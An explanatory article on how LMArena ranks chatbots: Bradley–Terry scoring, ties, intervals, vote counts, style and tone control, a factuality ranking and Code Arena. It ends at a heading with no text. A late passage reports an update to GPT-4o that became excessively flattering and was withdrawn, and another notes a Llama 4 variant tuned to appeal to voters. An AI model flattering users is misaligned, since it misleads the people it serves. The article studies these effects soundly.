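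Just over half of the requests in 2025 were in English, down from 77% in the project's first nine months. The other most common languages were Polish, Russian and Chinese, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). Polish has far fewer speakers than Spanish or Hindi, so the mix of languages seems to depend on where the site became popular.

Much less is known about the voters, because Arena doesn't publish their ages, countries or jobs. It has separate rankings for fields such as law and medicine, but it assigns votes to them based on the request, so a vote in the legal ranking may come from a lawyer or from a tenant with a legal question. By contrast, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 paid participants in Britain and the United States and sorted them into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics. This lets researchers check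 whether older and younger people prefer different models, which they can't do with Arena's public votes. However, paid participants may care less about the answers than people who came with their own questions.

A small number of people may also cast a large share of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes it studied from 2023 and 2024. The public log made this measurable by giving each voter a code based on their network address. The 2025 data identify voters only within a single session, so outsiders can't tell whether that share has changed.

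### Rising standards

Chen and colleagues mainly studied whether voters become harder to please. Users often complain that a model has got worse, and sometimes it has, because the provider changed it. To rule out such changes, they looked only at models that stay the same, either because the provider had published a fixed, dated version or because the weights were public. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They checked whether the same two models got more "both are bad" votes over time.

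For a given pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The voters' choice between the two models changed much less. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9 points during 2023, but that year had few votes and few models, so the later figures deserve more weight.

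One possible explanation is that users began asking harder questions. When the researchers adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the requests, the rise was still 1.57 points a month, and it was 1.30 on easy, one-turn requests in English. The log doesn't contain the requests, so they may have become harder in ways that the adjustments missed. Fussier people may also have joined. Later newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, but the same voters also became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. (A "voter" here is a network address, which several people may share.) The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI and either expected more or looked more closely for mistakes. The data can't show which. They also end in August 2024, so it isn't known whether standards have kept rising at that pace.

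This makes the raw share of "both bad" votes nearly useless for comparing results over time. Across all battles, the share barely changed between May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%), even though models had improved so much that an average one from the later month would have been expected to score 78% against an average one from the earlier month. Among English-language battles, Caoui's figures then show a fall from 18.8% in mid-2024 to 11.4% a year later. Better models, more forgiving voters or the site's new design could explain that fall, and the percentage alone can't show which.

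Arena scores are safer because they depend on which of two models people prefer at the time, but they are not completely immune. For example, a ranking might count a "both bad" vote as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins two-thirds of the other votes, and 10 votes in 100 are "both bad", it gets 60 wins and 10 half-wins, or 65%. If 40 votes are "both bad", it gets 40 wins and 40 half-wins, or 60%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks even though neither model has changed.

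Comparisons are most reliable between models that were judged by the same voters in the same months. The gap between a model retired in 2024 and one released in 2026 is less reliable because it depends on a chain of battles against other models, with different voters asking different questions.

Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanging models in the battles for comparison. They tested the idea on 18 models, using the votes on other pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become. This cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. Arena's retirement policy makes the method harder to use, because it tends to remove the old models that would serve this purpose.

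## How votes are turned into scores

The gap between two Text Arena scores predicts how the models would do against each other. If model A leads model B by d points, the Bradley–Terry model gives this chance that A wins:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is 50% with no lead, 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil multiply the fitted strengths by 400 and add 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings. They call this step purely cosmetic.

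### Fitting all the votes at once

Nobody can observe a model's strength directly, so Arena's software estimates it by finding the scores that would make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With these scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so a small case can be worked out by hand.

Suppose users vote 100 times on each pair of three models. A beats B 64 times, B beats C 64 times, and A beats C 70 times. Each of the first two results corresponds to a 100-point lead, so A should lead C by 200 points and win 76 times. It won only 70, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points. No three scores can match all three results, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

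B won half of its 200 battles, and C's results mirror A's, so A's score should be as far above B's as C's is below it. A won 134 battles. A gap of 100 points predicts 64 wins against B and 76 against C, or 140 in total, which is too many. A gap of 80 predicts about 133, which is slightly too few, and a gap of 83 predicts 62 + 72 = 134. If B's score is 1000, A's is 1083 and C's is 917.

Model A's score depends partly on how model B did against model C. This lets Arena compare models that have rarely or never been matched against each other, but it also means that an odd result for one model affects its opponents' scores.

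### Uneven pairings and ties

Arena shows some pairs much more often than others. If A and C had met 400 times in the example, with A still winning 70%, that pair would count for more in an ordinary fit, and A's lead over C would fall from 166 points to about 154 even though neither model had changed. To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that Arena would pick that pair. Each vote on a pair that appears four times as often gets a quarter of the weight, which brings the lead back to 166.

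They count a tie as half a win for each model. In the 2023 and 2024 log that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of votes were ties, not counting "both bad" votes. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a similar contest for browser games built by AI, counts "both bad" votes as half-wins too.

When a tie counts as half a win, a 100-point lead means that the stronger model's wins plus half of the ties come to 64% of all votes. The usual reading, that the stronger model wins 64% of decisive votes, is therefore exact only if there are no ties. If a third of the votes are ties, the stronger model has to win about 71% of the rest.

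Statisticians have other models that give a tie its own probability, which rises as two competitors get closer in strength. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried two of these on Arena's votes and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. The fit improved greatly when they let the tendency to tie differ from pair to pair, so some AI models evidently tie often for reasons other than being equally good.

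### Why Arena dropped chess ratings

Chatbot Arena first used Elo, the rating system from chess. Elo adjusts both players' ratings after every game, and the adjustment is larger when the result is a surprise. With a common chess setting, a win between equally rated players moves 16 points from the loser to the winner. Recent games therefore count for more than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve and decline, better than it suits a model that never changes. A model that won its first ten battles and lost the next ten would end up below one that did the reverse, even though both won ten and lost ten.

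In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting the scores to all the votes at once, so the order of the votes no longer affects the result. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a score updated after each vote never settles on a fixed value. This is useful if the models are changing but a drawback if they aren't.

The new method assumes that each model stays the same, but a provider can change a hosted model without notice. Arena had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When it switched methods and separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that users would prefer the March version in about 57% of battles between the two. Chiang and colleagues warned that the gap might partly reflect a change in who was voting or in the opponents each version had faced.

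### What a small lead is worth

凤凰网 printed the top of the Text Arena list for August 31 to September 6, 2026. The last column here applies the formula to the leader's advantage over each model.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 | 50.4% |
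| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | 1499 ±10 | 3,240 | 51.2% |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ±9 | 5,125 | 51.9% |
| 12 | Kimi K3 (max) | 1489 ±5 | 18,090 | 52.6% |

If the scores are exactly right, the leader would beat the second model 503 times in 1,000 and the twelfth 526 times in 1,000. Most users would never notice the first difference and probably wouldn't notice the second. They might notice the difference in price, since Claude Opus 4.6 costs half as much per token as Claude Fable 5, and Muse Spark 1.2 costs an eighth as much as Fable 5 for input.

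The bootstrap can estimate the plus-or-minus figures by redrawing the votes at random many times and refitting the scores each time. Chiang and colleagues instead chose a formula called the sandwich estimator because it gave narrower intervals on large samples. The formula remains valid even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes imperfectly, but the interval is then for the best-fitting score, and even the best fit may describe the votes poorly.

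Extra votes add less precision to Arena's scores than a reader might expect. Claude Opus 4.6 (high) has about 25 times as many votes as Claude Fable 5.1. With simple random sampling, its interval would be about a fifth as wide, but it is more than a third as wide. The weighting may be part of the reason, since votes on common pairs count for less.

The first model leads the second by about 2 points, give or take 6, if the errors in the two scores are independent. So the second model could easily be better. The first model's lead over the twelfth is 18 points, give or take 7, which is hard to explain by chance.

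### When two ranks are a tie

Arena now ranks models strictly by score, with no shared places, and shows ties through the rank spread. The best rank in a model's spread is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, as under the old rule. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 1502 to 1512. Five other models in the top ten have intervals that reach above 1502, so its true rank could be sixth or possibly lower. Kimi K3's interval ends at 1494, and four models have intervals entirely above that, so its best possible rank is fifth.

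Arena says two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule counts too many models as tied, because a rank spread assumes that one model's score is at one end of its interval while every other model's score is at the opposite end. For example, the first and twelfth models count as tied because either could be fifth or sixth, even though their score intervals don't overlap and the 18-point lead is clearly distinguishable from zero. To choose between two particular models, it is better to compare their scores and intervals directly.

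### How many votes it takes

Separating two close models takes a very large number of direct votes. For a result near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of votes. A 2-point lead in score raises the expected share of votes only 0.29 percentage points above 50%, so it takes about 116,000 direct votes to bring the margin down to the size of the lead. Even then, a test would miss the lead about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the result down as up.

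*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a formula for the number of decisive votes, n, that a test needs to find a real difference between two models 90% of the time: n ≈ 2.63/δ². Here δ is the distance from an even split, so it is 0.1 if one model wins 60% of the votes. Halving δ quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Lead | Share of votes | Margin equals lead | 90% chance of detection |
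|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% | 116,000 votes | 317,000 votes |
| 18 points | 52.6% | 1,400 votes | 3,900 votes |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 50 votes | 130 votes |

In early September, Claude Fable 5 had only 27,189 votes across all its opponents. Arena compares two models using their results against shared opponents as well as the direct votes between them. But cutting the margin of error on the top two models' lead from 6 points to 2 would take about ten times as many votes for both, and probably more, given how slowly the margins have been shrinking.

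Lee checked how often this matters on older Arena data, using 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Most were easy to separate. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the votes, so 26 votes would have been enough. In six pairs, however, the stronger model won no more than 60%. A typical one of these needed about 500 votes, more than Arena usually collected for a pair. The leading models of 2026 are much closer to each other than the models in those six pairs.

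Lee proves that concentrating on the most revealing kinds of question can't save many votes if the difference between two models is spread thinly over every kind. This seems to be the normal case on Arena.

Lee also argues that fixed questions make models easier to separate. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from question to question on Arena as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions. But the paper's own figures don't fit Lee's further claim that MT-Bench produces wider margins between models. The median margin was 28.5 percentage points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena, and MT-Bench had a slightly larger share of near-ties. With only 15 pairs of models in one dataset and 34 in the other, neither difference is strong evidence.

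When a test finds no winner, Lee advises against reporting the result as evidence that the models are equally good, because it often means that the test was too small.

### Is one number per model enough?

Collecting more votes doesn't help if a single score per model can't describe the results accurately. When each model has one score, model A's results against model B and B's results against model C determine how often A should beat C. Researchers can compare that predicted rate with the actual votes.

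In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested whether the formula works for similar models, such as two versions of one model. They expected it to fail because of an old argument in the theory of choice. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so listeners will mostly agree on which is better. Comparing either recording with a different kind of music is more a matter of taste.

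One study used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. The researchers sorted the pairs of models by family before looking at the results, then fitted the usual scores together with a multiplier for each kind of relationship. A multiplier above 1 means the votes were more one-sided than the scores predict. It was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, while their results against the same opponents implied 60.3%.

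The effect is real but easy to overestimate. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%, but one of 55% to only 57%. The multipliers also leave out ties, which are more common between related models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Results from a newer set of 135,634 votes were in the same direction but less clear.

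The effect on the leaderboard is small because about 89% of the votes in the larger log are between unrelated models. Correcting for model family in that log moved scores by 2.2 points on average, and none by more than 8. The scores are least accurate when comparing one version of a model with the next, so the error matters most to people deciding whether to upgrade. Direct votes between the two versions are a better guide for them. In simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

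A model may also be strong for users of some languages and weak for users of others. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages, leaving out "both bad" votes, in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They fitted a separate ranking to each language and language family. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the language-family rankings, and Grok 4 came last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

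They conclude that the overall ranking is largely misleading, but some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each is matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But this happens whenever one model beats another 64 to 36, because 36 votes on each side cancel, and a ranking can be sound with that much disagreement. They also say that a model with a 50-point lead wins 53% of the time, but the formula gives 57%.

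Some of the language rankings also rest on as few as 50 votes, which is very little for ordering dozens of models. Moondra and colleagues tested how well the rankings predicted the same votes they were fitted to, which makes small groups look more consistent than they are. Random groups showed less spread than language groups, so language probably does matter. Someone who works in Arabic should look for results in Arabic, but how much the rankings shift between languages is uncertain.

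A preference for whichever answer comes first can also distort the scores. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in AI judges, the models that some rankings use in place of human voters. They reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets and added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each judge's preference for the first or second position. This reduced log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, by 14% to 23% on new questions. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 above Claude v1 into first place, which matched the human votes.

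One judge chose the first answer in a pair more than 99% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results stops such a judge from favouring either model, but good and bad models still look closer than they are, because few of the judge's votes depend on quality. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, small differences in quality appear only about 36% as large as they really are.

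Human voters on Arena seem to be much less affected by the position of the answers. In the 2025 votes, the right-hand answer won only slightly more often than the left-hand one. By the formula in *OSCAR*, a bias that small would shrink the gaps between models by less than a tenth of a percent. The preference for the left-hand answer in battles inside direct chats may be larger, but Arena doesn't report its size.

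No set of scores can represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that these arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for tone; and C, A, B for brevity. If voters choose whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities, A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on tone and brevity.

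If each of these wins is by 60 votes to 40, every model has 100 wins in 200 battles. The fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair has a clear favourite. More votes would only narrow the margins of error around the tied scores.

Such circles are possible on Arena, but they don't seem to matter much. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow for circular results predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores. Giving each AI model a single score is therefore good enough for a rough overall ranking, but it is less reliable for comparing two versions of the same model, or for users whose needs differ from those of the average voter.

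### What outsiders can recompute

LMArena has released a free ranking package called Arena-Rank. A few lines of code can run it on a public set of about 140,000 votes from 2025 and produce scores with intervals. In the sample output in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first at 1124, give or take 6.5, and an earlier preview of the same model is second at 1098, give or take 16. These scores come from the plain Bradley–Terry model, but the package also includes style control, which adjusts for length and formatting.

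Non-experts can build a leaderboard from Arena's votes. Model AI Assignments' *Ranking Large Language Models with LMArena* is a 6-to-10-hour assignment in which students do this and test the effect of style. Outsiders can also change the method, for example by dropping ties or fitting one language at a time, and see whether the order changes. Most of the tests in this section were possible only because Arena had published votes.

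But nobody outside Arena can recompute the September 2026 list from the 2025 votes, because models such as Claude Fable 5 didn't exist when users cast those votes. The package also starts from a finished table of votes. LMArena deliberately separated it from the steps that collect and filter votes, so running it doesn't test the filters. The weighting is also hard to check, because it depends on how often Arena meant to show each pair of models, which outsiders can only estimate from the votes they have.

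The 2025 data also don't identify voters across sessions, so outsiders can't check whether a few very active people make the intervals too narrow. A hundred votes from one person with firm tastes provide less information than a hundred votes from different people. In the older log, Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of results around the Bradley–Terry predictions was 1.71 times what would be expected from independent votes. Repeat voters and the model's poor fit for some pairs could both contribute. If repeat voters were the whole explanation, intervals that treat every vote as independent would need to be about 30% wider. The figure was only 1.13 in the newer data, which is reassuring, but that set has far fewer votes per pair, which makes such problems harder to detect.

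## What voters reward: style, tone and accuracy

Better statistics can't help if voters choose a worse answer because it looks better. Suppose someone asks whether a common painkiller is safe to take with alcohol. One model answers correctly in two sentences. Another fills a page with headings, bullet points and bold warnings, but gets a fact wrong. The voter probably doesn't know enough to spot the mistake, but can see that the second answer looks more thorough.

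Longer answers win more often. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same base model. Conference visitors and people online then compared the assistants without seeing their names. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a rival vote ranking. An answer there won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

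These figures don't show that people like length for its own sake. Longer answers may contain more useful information, or the better models may write more.

### How style control works

Arena tries to separate these effects with style control, a method from *Does style matter?*, a 2024 article by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena. The method counts the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in each answer. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore becomes 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The method then converts each result into standard deviations, so that a value of 1 is a fairly typical gap for that feature.

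These four numbers, z₁ to z₄, go into the same regression that produces the scores. If model A leads model B by d points, the chance that A wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(d + b)/400)), where b = 174 × (c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Here b is the head start, in Arena points, that A gets from its style in that battle. The regression estimates the coefficients c₁ to c₄ together with the models' scores. It can do this because the same two models are compared many times, and A's answer is longer in some battles and shorter in others. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length instead of to A.

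LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. This means an answer that is one standard deviation longer has an advantage of about 43 points, and would win 56% of the time against an equally strong model's answer. For comparison, 18 points separated first place from twelfth on the Text Arena list of early September 2026.

The other three coefficients were close to zero, but they are hard to interpret separately because long answers also tend to contain lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

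The adjustment changed the 2024 ranking a lot, though ChatGPT-4o stayed first. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. At first users had to select the adjusted view, but Huang and colleagues report that it has been the default since May 2025. Arena made an exception in August 2025 for Search Arena, its ranking of answers that draw on web searches, because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

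### Newer estimates

Huang and colleagues used the same method in two rounds of voting in October 2026. Between rounds, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three days to improve it.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
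| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Lists mattered much more to these voters than to Arena's voters in 2024. Between the rounds, the effect of length more than doubled and the effect of bold text disappeared, but either change could be chance because the estimates are based on only 795 and 1,096 votes.

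Style made a large difference to the scores. In the first round NVIDIA's assistant, included for comparison, scored 1182, against 1161 for the best of the agents' assistants. With style control the two were almost level, at 1094 and 1095, and the gap between the best and worst of the agents' assistants shrank from 365 points to 208. Some of these assistants gave very short answers, so style probably matters less among the leading commercial models.

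Scale AI adjusts for length and formatting too, and for how long an answer takes to load. Its voters tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth. The ranking therefore depends partly on which features the operator counts as style.

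### Tone

In April 2025 LMArena published a similar adjustment for tone. It counted the emojis in each answer and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every class except negative, including very negative answers, which beat them 54% to 46%. LMArena attributed this last result to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

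When Arena adjusted its rankings for tone as well as length and formatting, Grok 3 fell, and so did the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to voters. Claude 3.7, which has a more sober tone, rose.

The 64% figure probably overstates how much voters like cheerfulness, since cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* analysed 115,396 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025 with many more features held constant, including the accuracy of each answer. It estimates that an answer with a positive tone wins only about 51% of the time against an otherwise identical answer, and that one with emojis wins about 52%. The study didn't separate positive from very positive answers, so it may have missed a stronger effect for the very positive ones.

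### Whether style should count

One objection to style control is that style is part of quality. A clear table can save a reader several minutes, and a score that ignores it leaves out something users value. Arena itself wrote in 2026 that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well.

Another problem, which LMSYS acknowledged, is statistical. A model that works through a maths problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. When such answers win, the regression attributes some of that success to style, so the model loses points it earned by being correct. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two effects.

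One of the assistants in *RSI Arena* shows how hard it is to separate the effect of length from that of usefulness. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, when its median answer was only 61 tokens long. After the agent studied the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the assistant's gap to NVIDIA's shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Style control may have been too weak to adjust for such a large change in length. But 61 tokens is only a few sentences, too short for many questions, so much of the added text was probably useful. Longer answers also weren't the only way to please voters. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's.

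The best argument for style control is that users can change a model's style more easily than its knowledge. They can ask for short answers without bullet points, but they can't make a model know more law by asking. *The Value of Personalization* offers some support for this argument. Its researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro what a simulated user liked, and estimated that the user would prefer the resulting answer to the ordinary one 68% of the time. That estimate comes from a statistical model of past votes rather than new votes, and a large part of the gain came from users' preferences about links.

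People also disagree about style. The same study estimates that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emojis, although only 9% prefer shorter answers. An unadjusted score rewards a model for matching the average voter's taste, which many users don't share. The adjusted score is probably more useful to a company that will write its own instructions for the model, and the unadjusted score to someone who will use the model without customizing it.

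### Checking the facts

Style control doesn't check whether an answer is true. It can reduce the advantage of a long, handsome answer, but it does so whether the answer is right or wrong. On July 14, 2026, Arena introduced a factuality ranking that deals with errors directly. It covers Text Arena and Search Arena and works as follows:

1. Arena picks a random sample of battles. The first release covered about 130,000 from Text Arena and 40,000 from Search Arena.
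2. Software breaks each answer into separate claims and keeps those that are objective and that a web search could settle. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but a claim that the president is doing a good job doesn't.
3. Several AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.
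4. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factual contest, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.
5. A single regression fits the models' scores to both the human votes and the factual results, with a default weight of 25% on the facts.

Text Arena's answers contained about five checkable claims each, and 87% of them were true. In 24% of battles neither answer contained a checkable claim, so only the human vote counts. If only one answer contains checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true on the whole and loses when they are false.

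This method treats every claim in an answer as equally important. An answer with nine trivial true claims and one dangerous error about a drug dose would score about 90%, beating an answer with four true claims and one harmless error about a date. A provider could also raise its model's average by having it add obvious facts.

Using AI checkers is another possible weakness, since Arena has found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Checking claims against web pages should leave less room for this bias than choosing a favourite answer, but may not remove it.

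As Arena increased the weight on facts, most of the models voters liked best lost points. OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open-weight models also fell, with Mistral Medium 3.5 among the exceptions.

Newer models weren't always more accurate. Gemini 2.5 was still the most factual Gemini series, and Grok 4.1 was much less factual than Grok 4. OpenAI was the only provider whose flagship models had steadily improved in both factual accuracy and votes. These results are for models available in July 2026, and all of these providers except Baidu have had a newer model on Arena's lists since then.

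The right weight depends on how much a user cares about accuracy compared with everything else, so no statistical method can determine it. At 0%, the ranking is the ordinary vote ranking. At 100%, a model that never made a checkable claim would never lose, since it would tie with truthful answers and beat false ones. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that 25% is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting what people prefer. That may suit a general audience. Users can't change the weight, though, and a law firm would probably want a higher one, especially as Arena found that claims were least accurate in legal and government tasks.

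The factuality view is also off by default, so readers have to find it among the leaderboard's filters. Arena hasn't given a specific reason, but it warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. It may also want more experience with the method before changing the ranking most people see. For now, the standard Text Arena ranking adjusts for answer length but not for factual accuracy.

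### Confident error and flattery

Arena found only a weak correlation between how much voters like a model and how accurate it is. Voters still seem to care about accuracy, which had a larger effect on votes than anything else measured in *The Value of Personalization*.

Its researchers had an AI model grade every answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, then estimated how an average voter would choose between two otherwise similar answers. The voter would pick an answer graded 7 over one graded 3 73% of the time, but would pick a perfect answer over one graded 7 only 57% of the time. So voters usually reject the less accurate answer when its errors are serious, but often choose it when they are small.

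This helps explain Arena's weak correlation. Only 9% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between the models' averages, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Voters may reject every bad answer they see, but if the leading models give bad answers about equally often, those votes do little to separate them in the ranking.

Length can outweigh a small error. In these data, an answer roughly three times as long as its rival wins an estimated 60% of the time if everything else is equal. By the same estimates, a long answer graded 7 would beat a shorter perfect one with about 52% of the votes. Accuracy also mattered less for the kinds of request where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

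About 16% of users seemed to give accuracy no weight at all. That figure is uncertain because the researchers assumed that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without that assumption, the data are equally consistent with 10% of users mildly preferring inaccuracy. Grading errors may also explain some of the apparent indifference. When the researchers sorted the grades into low, middle and high, a second AI judge agreed with the first on about 81% of answers.

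A confident tone alone appears to win few votes. With accuracy and other features equal, an assertive answer would beat a tentative one only about 51% of the time. An assertive answer graded 7 would win 44% of the time against a tentative answer with a perfect grade. When a confident but mistaken answer wins on Arena, it is more likely because the voter didn't notice the mistake or because the answer was longer.

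There is less evidence about whether voters reward flattery. Studies of tone don't settle the question, because an answer can be cheerful and still tell users they are wrong, or calmly agree with everything they say. The clearest warning comes from outside Arena, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, and that training on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Those users were rating single answers, though, and Arena voters may be harder to fool when they see a flattering answer beside an honest one.

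Arena's factuality ranking would catch some flattery, such as agreeing with a user who has the wrong date for a battle. It would miss excessive praise for a weak poem, because Arena doesn't check opinions.

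## How Code Arena and Agent Arena rank models on longer tasks

A voter can read a chat answer in a minute or two. It is harder to judge a model that builds a whole application or works for half an hour with software tools, because much of the work is out of sight. Arena has two rankings for such tasks. In Code Arena, users still vote between two results. In Agent Arena, each user works with one model, and Arena infers how good the model is from what happens during the session.

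### From request to vote in Code Arena

In Code Arena, a user asks two unnamed models to build an app. Arena's announcement gives the example "Build a markdown editor with dark mode" (markdown is a simple notation for formatting text). Each model plans the job, then carries it out with tools for creating, reading and editing files, and can correct files it has already written. The user can watch the app in a live preview while the model works, and can also look at the code. Arena logs every action and saves a copy of the result. The user tries both apps, may ask for changes, and votes. Arena then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as it does for Text Arena.

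Arena calls all this reproducible, and anyone with the link can reopen a saved app. But the result may not repeat, because the same request may well produce two different apps the next time, and another voter may choose differently.

The announcement lists three criteria: functionality (whether the app does what it is supposed to do), usability (whether it is clear, responsive and intuitive) and fidelity (whether it matches the design or behaviour the user asked for). Voters are also meant to consider design and taste, and must combine all these judgements into one choice between two apps.

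As in Arena's other battles, the vote doesn't record the user's reason, so nobody can tell which criterion decided it. The criteria also overlap, since a missing dark mode counts against both functionality and fidelity. Arena could ask users to vote on each criterion separately, but three questions per battle would probably put many of them off.

Arena has instead divided the ranking by type of task. In May 2026 it analysed more than 250,000 requests and added separate lists for the main kinds of web development. In November it added one for 3D work. These lists are useful to someone who builds only dashboards or only games.

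### Why Arena discarded the WebDev Arena votes

Code Arena replaced WebDev Arena, a contest that started in December 2024. When Code Arena opened in November 2025, InfoQ (2025) reported that the new ranking did not yet include the older votes. In its announcement, Arena ruled out including them at all, because the two systems used different scoring and had models work under different conditions.

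One of those conditions had a large effect. WebDev Arena made each model return its whole app as a single file in a fixed data format. If a model couldn't produce the format, a small OpenAI model converted its output. When Arena ran the same models with and without the format, they scored 13 to 89 points higher without it. The largest gain, for a Gemini model, means that the unrestricted version would beat the restricted one in five battles out of eight. The old scores therefore partly measured how well each model handled the format, and merging them into the new list would have carried over that penalty.

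The old votes do show that users notice when an app is broken. Users rated both apps bad in 18% of battles, often because a model had used a software library that didn't exist or written code that wouldn't compile. Plain ties made up only about 8%. Arena concluded that apps are easier to tell apart than chat answers.

Many of the votes were on the sample requests that Arena showed on its start page. Removing repeated requests cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but changed the order of only a few models.

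### What the full-stack ranking added

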